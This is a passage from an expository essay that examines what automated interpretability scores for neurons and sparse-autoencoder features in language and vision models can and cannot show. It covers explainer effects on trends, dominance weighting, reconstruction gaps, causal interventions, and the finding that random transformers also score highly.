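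The pattern also doesn't hold in every model. In Oikarinen and Weng's ratings, the first layer of each image network had the highest average, about 0.81. The lowest average was in the fourth of five layers for the ResNet-18 (0.41) and the third for the ResNet-50 (0.55), and both networks rose to 0.70 in the last layer. Neurons in very early layers often detect colours, which a single word describes well.

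Bills and colleagues got higher scores with other activation functions. This result is closer to an experiment than a comparison between released models is, because the researchers chose what to change. One of the functions they tried was sparse, which could raise the attainable score. If the function sets weak activations to zero, it removes background variation that no phrase predicts, and the correlation rises even though the strong activations respond to the same text as before. A phrase would then really describe the neuron better, but whether the whole network becomes easier to understand depends on what happens to the information that the weak activations carried.

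### Trends over the years

Published scores have gone up since 2023, but the increase doesn't establish a trend in the models because the metric, the units and the explainer's prompt all changed. The typical GPT-2 XL neuron scored around 0.15, while Paulo and colleagues reported medians of 0.74 and 0.76 for SAE features a year later. The first number is a correlation and the others are accuracies. In the explainer's prompt, EleutherAI replaced OpenAI's list of tokens and activations with ordinary text in which special markers enclose the strongly active tokens.

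Even when the measure and the kind of unit stay the same, a better explainer can hide a decline in interpretability from one model to the next. The table gives invented mean scores for an old and a new model, each explained by an old and a new explainer and graded by the same scorer.

| | Old explainer | New explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| New model | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Researchers normally publish only two of these four numbers, because they score each model with the explainer available at the time. The published average rises from 0.30 to 0.40, even though the average score falls by 0.10 from the older model to the newer one when either explainer is held fixed. The new explainer adds 0.20 to both models' averages, which is more than the 0.10 decline.

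Filling in the other two cells is usually practical, since old models such as GPT-2 remain available and a random sample of units is enough to estimate an average. The result may be less clear than in the table. If the new model scored 0.55 with the new explainer, it would look worse than the old model under the old explainer but better under the new explainer. The direction of the trend would then depend on the pipeline, and the attainable scores could be higher for either model.

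He and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in the experiments described earlier. With GPT-4o mini as explainer, the first layer tested in Gemma 2 27B scored much higher than the first layer tested in Gemma 2 9B. With GPT-5 as explainer, it scored slightly lower. A researcher who used only GPT-4o mini could have reported that features get clearer as models get larger, while one who used only GPT-5 could have reported that they don't.

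### Vision models judged without text

Another way to avoid the explainer's influence is to leave out verbal explanations. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images activates the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses.

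With natural images as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, a small network from almost a decade earlier, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. In most models, a layer's depth did not predict how well people did, but in the two models trained on 400 million captioned images, people did much better on later layers than on early ones.

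Nobody wrote a description, so a bad explainer or a missing word could not lower these scores. But the example images still act as an explanation, and their type affected the results. Synthetic images optimised to activate the unit helped people less than natural ones, and a unit that was clear from one kind was often unclear from the other. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that the models might already be interpretable by a method nobody has found.

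The score of 80 per cent also holds only for the extremes of a unit's activity. The team repeated the test on two models with new images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Units that did well on the easy test did not reliably do well on the harder one, so the difficulty of the test partly determines which units count as interpretable.

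In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. People should have dropped to the 50 per cent baseline, but they were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently because the least activating images let them rule out one of the answers.

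The original study put the ResNet-50 ahead of the transformer, at 83 per cent against 80. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline and get the opposite order, with 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer. I find this reversal less secure than the problem that prompted it, because dividing each margin by the gap between the model's baseline and 100 per cent gives 57.5 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 56.9 for the transformer, practically a tie. The control does show that a three-point lead in raw accuracy was too small to rank these two models.

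In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test with a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to a set of examples $E$, with plus signs for strongly activating images and minus signs for weakly activating ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer rises with

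$$\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

The automated score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow, and at 0.98 on averages for whole models. When people were tested on units that no one had examined before, they did best on those with the highest predicted scores and worst on those with the lowest.

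Automation let the team score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models had less interpretable units on average, and interpretability also fell as accuracy rose during training. Because the study scored whole populations of units, sampling error is no longer a concern. The earlier study scored only 84 units per model and picked a layer first, then a unit within it, which gave small layers as much weight as large ones.

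The larger study probably shares the baseline problem. If the strong examples are uninformative, the two terms with $E^+$ cancel, leaving $s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)$. This difference is positive whenever weakly activating images resemble one another, so a unit can score above chance even when the examples give no clue to what activates it. If that resemblance varies between kinds of model, it could account for part of the trend, but nobody has yet measured the baseline for all 835 models. Zimmermann and colleagues state that the score is not a general property of a unit, because it depends on the explanation method.

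Colin and colleagues designed a new test that people could not pass by ruling out a wrong answer. People saw examples of an SAE feature and clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image. A conventionally trained transformer (ViT-B) scored 86, where 50 is chance, and four general-purpose models, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80. Written descriptions gave similar results. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking test, so their confidence is a poor guide when comparing models.

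The paper also describes interpretability as unrelated to performance, which is hard to establish with only six models. One of the correlations was −0.77 and was still not statistically significant. The negative trend over 835 models is compatible with the absence of a significant trend over six.

### Comparisons that hold up

Some comparisons between populations of scores remain sound, provided that the claim matches what the researchers kept fixed.

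| Comparison | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One model's share of scores above a cut-off | The high scores survive on fresh text | A floor on the share of units explainable at that level |
| Two explainers on the same units | The scorer is equally accurate with both | Which explainer describes those units better |
| Two models with the same explainer, scorer, type of text and layer weights | The amount of noise is similar, or the comparison uses means | Which model this pipeline explains better |
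| The same two models' attainable scores | Differences in explanation gap and scorer error are smaller than the difference in scores | Which model's units can be explained better |
| Audits of random samples from two models | The detection rate is known for each model | Which model has more explainable units |

Most published claims about architectures and trends draw the conclusion in the fourth row from evidence that supports only the third. Repeating the comparison with several dissimilar explainers makes this inference safer, because their blind spots are less likely to favour the same model.

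Audits are the most direct way to support a claim about the units, but their results depend on the detection rate, the share of existing good explanations that the search finds. Suppose a team finds good explanations for 12 per cent of one model's low scorers and 25 per cent of another's. If the detection rate is 50 per cent in both models, the true shares of low scorers with good explanations are 24 and 50 per cent. If it is 40 per cent in the first model and 90 per cent in the second, the true shares are 30 and 28 per cent, which reverses the order. The team would have to test its search on units with known meanings in each model before ranking the two.

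## From explained units to how much of a model is understood

Even if each unit had the best explanation that a short phrase allows and each score were accurate, the share of units with high scores would be a sound result only about the units. It would not be the share of the model that people understand, because some units are far more active than others, SAE features only approximate a layer's activity, and one unit's effect can depend on what the others do.

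### Four measures of the understood share

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of units | Count the units whose explanations score above a cut-off, and divide by the number of units |
| Share of activation | Add up the activation of those units, and divide by the total activation |
| Share of behaviour | Replace all activations with predictions made from the explanations, and measure how much of the model's performance survives |
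| Share of causal effects | Use the explanations to predict how the output will change when someone alters the units, and measure how much of the change the predictions capture |

Histograms of scores give only the share of units. OpenAI's ablation score is a measure of behaviour, but for one neuron at a time.

In a hypothetical SAE with 1,000 features that all fire with the same strength, 900 have perfect explanations and each fires on 1 per cent of tokens. The other 100 have no good explanation, and each fires on 9 per cent. On average, nine explained and nine unexplained features are active at each token. The explanations therefore cover 90 per cent of the features but only 50 per cent of the activation.

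Neither figure determines the share of behaviour. Holding the 100 frequent features at their averages would barely change the model's performance if they have little effect on the next-token prediction, but performance would collapse if nearly every prediction depends on them.

Real sets of features can be more uneven than this. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that some transcoder features nearly copy a single neuron. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In the late layers of a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, these near-copies made up 5.9 per cent of the features but 57.9 per cent of all firings. An explainer that failed only on them would explain 94 per cent of the features but less than half of the firings.

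The share of units explained also depends on how many features researchers train. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders ranging from about 32,000 to 1 million features. The number of neuron-like features rose only from 8,100 to 11,500, so their share of all features fell from about 25 to 1 per cent. Their share of firings fell less, from 25 to 13 per cent. Someone who could explain only the neuron-like features could therefore report explaining either 25 or 1 per cent of the features for the same layer, depending on the size of the transcoder.

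### Whether the most active features are explained worse

If explanations were equally good for frequent and rare features, weighting by activation would make little difference. Zhang and Wang test this in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They define the dominance of feature $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If a feature has an activation of 6 on an input where the activations of all other features add up to 14, its dominance on that input is 0.3. Mean dominance is the average over many inputs.

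The SAEs in the study had about 4,000 to 128,000 features. The ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation per input, and the top thirty accounted for 13 per cent. In some SAEs, the top ten accounted for more than 30 per cent. In an SAE with 16,000 features, ten features are only 0.06 per cent of the total.

To compare explanations, Zhang and Wang divided each SAE's features into quarters by mean dominance and sampled 20 features from each quarter. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was both explainer and judge. As explainer, it read 20 strongly activating passages for each feature and wrote a one-sentence explanation of at most 15 words. As judge, it read that explanation and three new passages, which had activated the feature strongly, moderately and weakly, and ranked the passages by expected activation. The score is the share of rankings that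 were entirely correct, so guessing would give 17 per cent.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8 per cent on average, and the other three quarters averaged 64.1 per cent. The dominant quarter scored lower than the others in 65 per cent of the SAEs. The difference is small, at 0.28 standard deviations, but statistically clear because the sample is large.

The deficit also varied with the design of the SAE. The dominant quarter scored 5.9 points lower than the rest in BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 points lower in TopK SAEs, both of which fix how many features can be active. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs it scored 1.7 and 1.1 points higher, but neither difference was significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that their training settings left too many features active in these two designs. On artificial data with 128 known concepts and better-controlled sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs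 showed the deficit, but only 3 of 15 Gated ones did.

The test could be harder for dominant features. A feature that fires very often has many passages with nearly the same high activation, which are hard to rank. However, the average deficit remained when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing frequencies. It also remained when they allowed longer explanations, so the 15-word limit does not seem to be the cause.

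A deficit of this size hardly changes the average score. If every feature has equal weight, the two figures combine to about 63.5 per cent. Weighting by activation would lower the average only to 61.8 per cent, even if the dominant quarter accounted for all of the activation. The top-ranked features could still be much worse, because the study sampled 20 features from a quarter that can contain thousands and would rarely have included any of the top ten. Sun and colleagues found that features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens are hard to interpret from text, and these features are the most likely to be in the top ten.

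Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only how active a feature is. A feature adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the layer's reconstructed vector, so a strongly active feature with a short direction $d_i$ may add little. Its effect on the output also depends on how later layers process that vector.

### What SAE features leave out

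Explanations of SAE features cover at most the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ that the features add up to, and not the remainder $x - \hat{x}$. The usual measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. An FVU of 0.2 means that the features reproduce 80 per cent of the variance.

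A very low FVU can be misleading, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrate. Many language models produce a few enormous values at certain positions in a text, largely regardless of what the text is about. These values can put almost all of a layer's variance along one direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

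$$\text{FVU}_{\text{other directions}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w}$$

In a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, $w$ was about 99.9 per cent. The SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but failed to explain 33 per cent of the variance in the other directions, where most information about the text presumably lies. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, their standard SAEs failed to explain 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. These SAEs were fairly small and trained on 5 million tokens. The distortion was milder in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs that Google released, where the FVU outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the reported FVU.

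We can combine reconstruction with explanation scores to estimate how much of a layer's variance the explanations capture. Let $w_i$ be feature $i$'s share of the reconstructed variance and $r_i$ the correlation score of its explanation. If the features vary independently, the captured share is roughly

$$(1 - \text{FVU}) \sum_i w_i\, r_i^2$$

If every feature of the Qwen SAE had an explanation that scored 0.8, all of them would count as well explained under OpenAI's threshold. The explanations would still capture just $0.67 \times 0.64$, or 43 per cent, of the variance outside the dominant direction.

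The reconstructed share also depends on the text, so a figure obtained on one kind of text may not hold for another. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text from a single domain explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models.

The remainder affects the model's output. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided the remainder into a part that is a linear function of the layer's activity and a part that is not. When the researchers added each part back to the reconstruction while Gemma 2 9B ran, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the part's size.

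To measure behaviour directly, researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and calculate the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L$ is the model's average loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the layer's activity. If, for example, the loss is 3.0 for the model, 3.35 with the SAE and 10 with zeros, the loss recovered is 95 per cent. But an increase of 0.35 in the loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 30 per cent, since $e^{-0.35} \approx 0.70$. The score is high because replacing a whole layer with zeros raises the loss so much that most reconstructions look good in comparison.

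Two methods can also rank differently on how much variance they explain and how well they preserve the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP at each token and passed the result through a linear map they had trained. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. The comparison may favour the neurons, because they trained the map partly to preserve those predictions. Still, it shows that some of the variance a transcoder reproduces has little influence on the model's predictions.

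### Interactions between units

A researcher who measures causal effects by removing one unit at a time cannot simply add up the results. Let $\Delta(A)$ be the damage to the model's predictions from removing feature $A$, and $\Delta(A,B)$ the damage from removing $A$ and $B$ together. Their interaction is

$$I = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

If features $A$ and $B$ push the model in opposite directions and cancel, removing either one does damage but removing both does none, so separate removals overstate their importance. Separate removals miss the features' importance if each can substitute for the other, because only removing both does damage.

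Delisle and Tan found signs of cancellation in real SAEs. Several features together rebuild the dominant direction, and each also has a component in other directions. These extra components appear to cancel as long as all the features are present. Such features were about 1 per cent of the total, but in the most affected model they accounted for 66 times their proportional share of the damage from removing features one at a time. When the researchers removed only the extra components of the most important features and left the dominant direction intact, they still got 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

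Many of these features depend on the random start of the SAE's training. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match when the team trained another SAE on the same data from a different random start. Of 50 features chosen at random, about 27 had no match. If someone explained the features with the largest effects and added up those effects, the total would partly reflect the particular SAE rather than the model. Removing the dominant direction before training largely solved this problem, and 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 then had a match.

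Two features with different explanations can also have nearly the same effect. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fire together, but their directions are similar. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activity on 18 prompts, both made the token "aim" more likely, by about the same amount. With accurate explanations of when they fire, these features would count as two explained units, but a reader would not learn from the explanations that they do much the same thing.

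### Testing explanations by observation and intervention

Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL explanations by checking whether a neuron fires on the concept in its explanation and whether the model uses that neuron to process the concept.

For the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for other text that activated each neuron. The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the examples that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the examples on which the neurons fired. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing.

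Some of the errors suggest what a better explanation would be. The neuron explained as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced the adjectives with opposites such as "major" and "drastic".

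The intervention test, like Puri and colleagues' faithfulness score, measures effects on the output. It swaps activations between two prompts. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". The researchers run the first prompt but give the neuron the value it had on the second. If the model relies on this neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

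The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted. The team used 256 pairs for each task, on concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. Because a model may spread a concept over many neurons, they changed whole groups at once and compared three ways of choosing the group:

- by GPT-4's explanations and their scores;
- at random;
- by how closely each neuron's activity followed the concept in the test prompts.

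Neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks. On numbers, they did better than random neurons but still far worse than those chosen by activity. The activity method had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, but its success shows that neurons with a causal role existed and that GPT-4's explanations mostly failed to identify them.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked the concept, over a thousand in all, accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. In middle and later layers, they had to change several consecutive layers together to see an effect. A sum of single-neuron effects would therefore have been close to zero on these tasks, however good the explanations were.

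### High scores in untrained networks

High scores could also reflect patterns in the text itself rather than anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) and the output weights.

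Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored relatively low. The study could also have missed small differences because it covered only 100 features per SAE.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the word "papers" had no consistent representation. Scores fell almost to chance. The control used the same test format, so clues in the format are unlikely to explain the random networks' high scores.

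The random networks have consistent token representations, and simple mathematics suggests why an SAE could find interpretable features in them. Suppose that a few items $z$ out of a large number are present in a text at any moment, and that the input represents them as $x = Dz$ plus noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + \text{noise}$$

The same few items are still present, but along new directions, which an SAE can still look for. A full transformer also includes nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps could even make the data easier for an SAE to reconstruct with few features, but they do not claim to know which mechanism explains the result.

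SAE reconstruction did not clearly distinguish trained networks from random ones either. Heap and colleagues found similar results for both, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70M.

Heap and colleagues themselves raise the best reply: SAEs may accurately describe the simple computation that a random network performs. One feature in an untrained network fired on the word "papers" in all of its published examples. An explanation that mentions this word predicts the feature's activity and deserves a high score. So every unit's score could be correct without being evidence of anything the model learned.

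This reply supports using the scores to measure units, but it weakens the case for using them to measure understanding. If a random network and a trained one both had good explanations for 80 per cent of their features, that figure could not show how much of the trained network's ability people understood, because the random network has no such ability. Subtracting one figure from the other would give zero, but that would not mean people understood nothing the trained network had learned, because the two networks may have different kinds of features.

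Features in trained and random networks do seem to differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens in a way their explanations still predicted. The researchers regard spread as only a rough sign of abstractness, and the control's patternless features had the widest spread of all. A feature with both a wide spread and a high score is better evidence of learning, because the random networks produced few like it.
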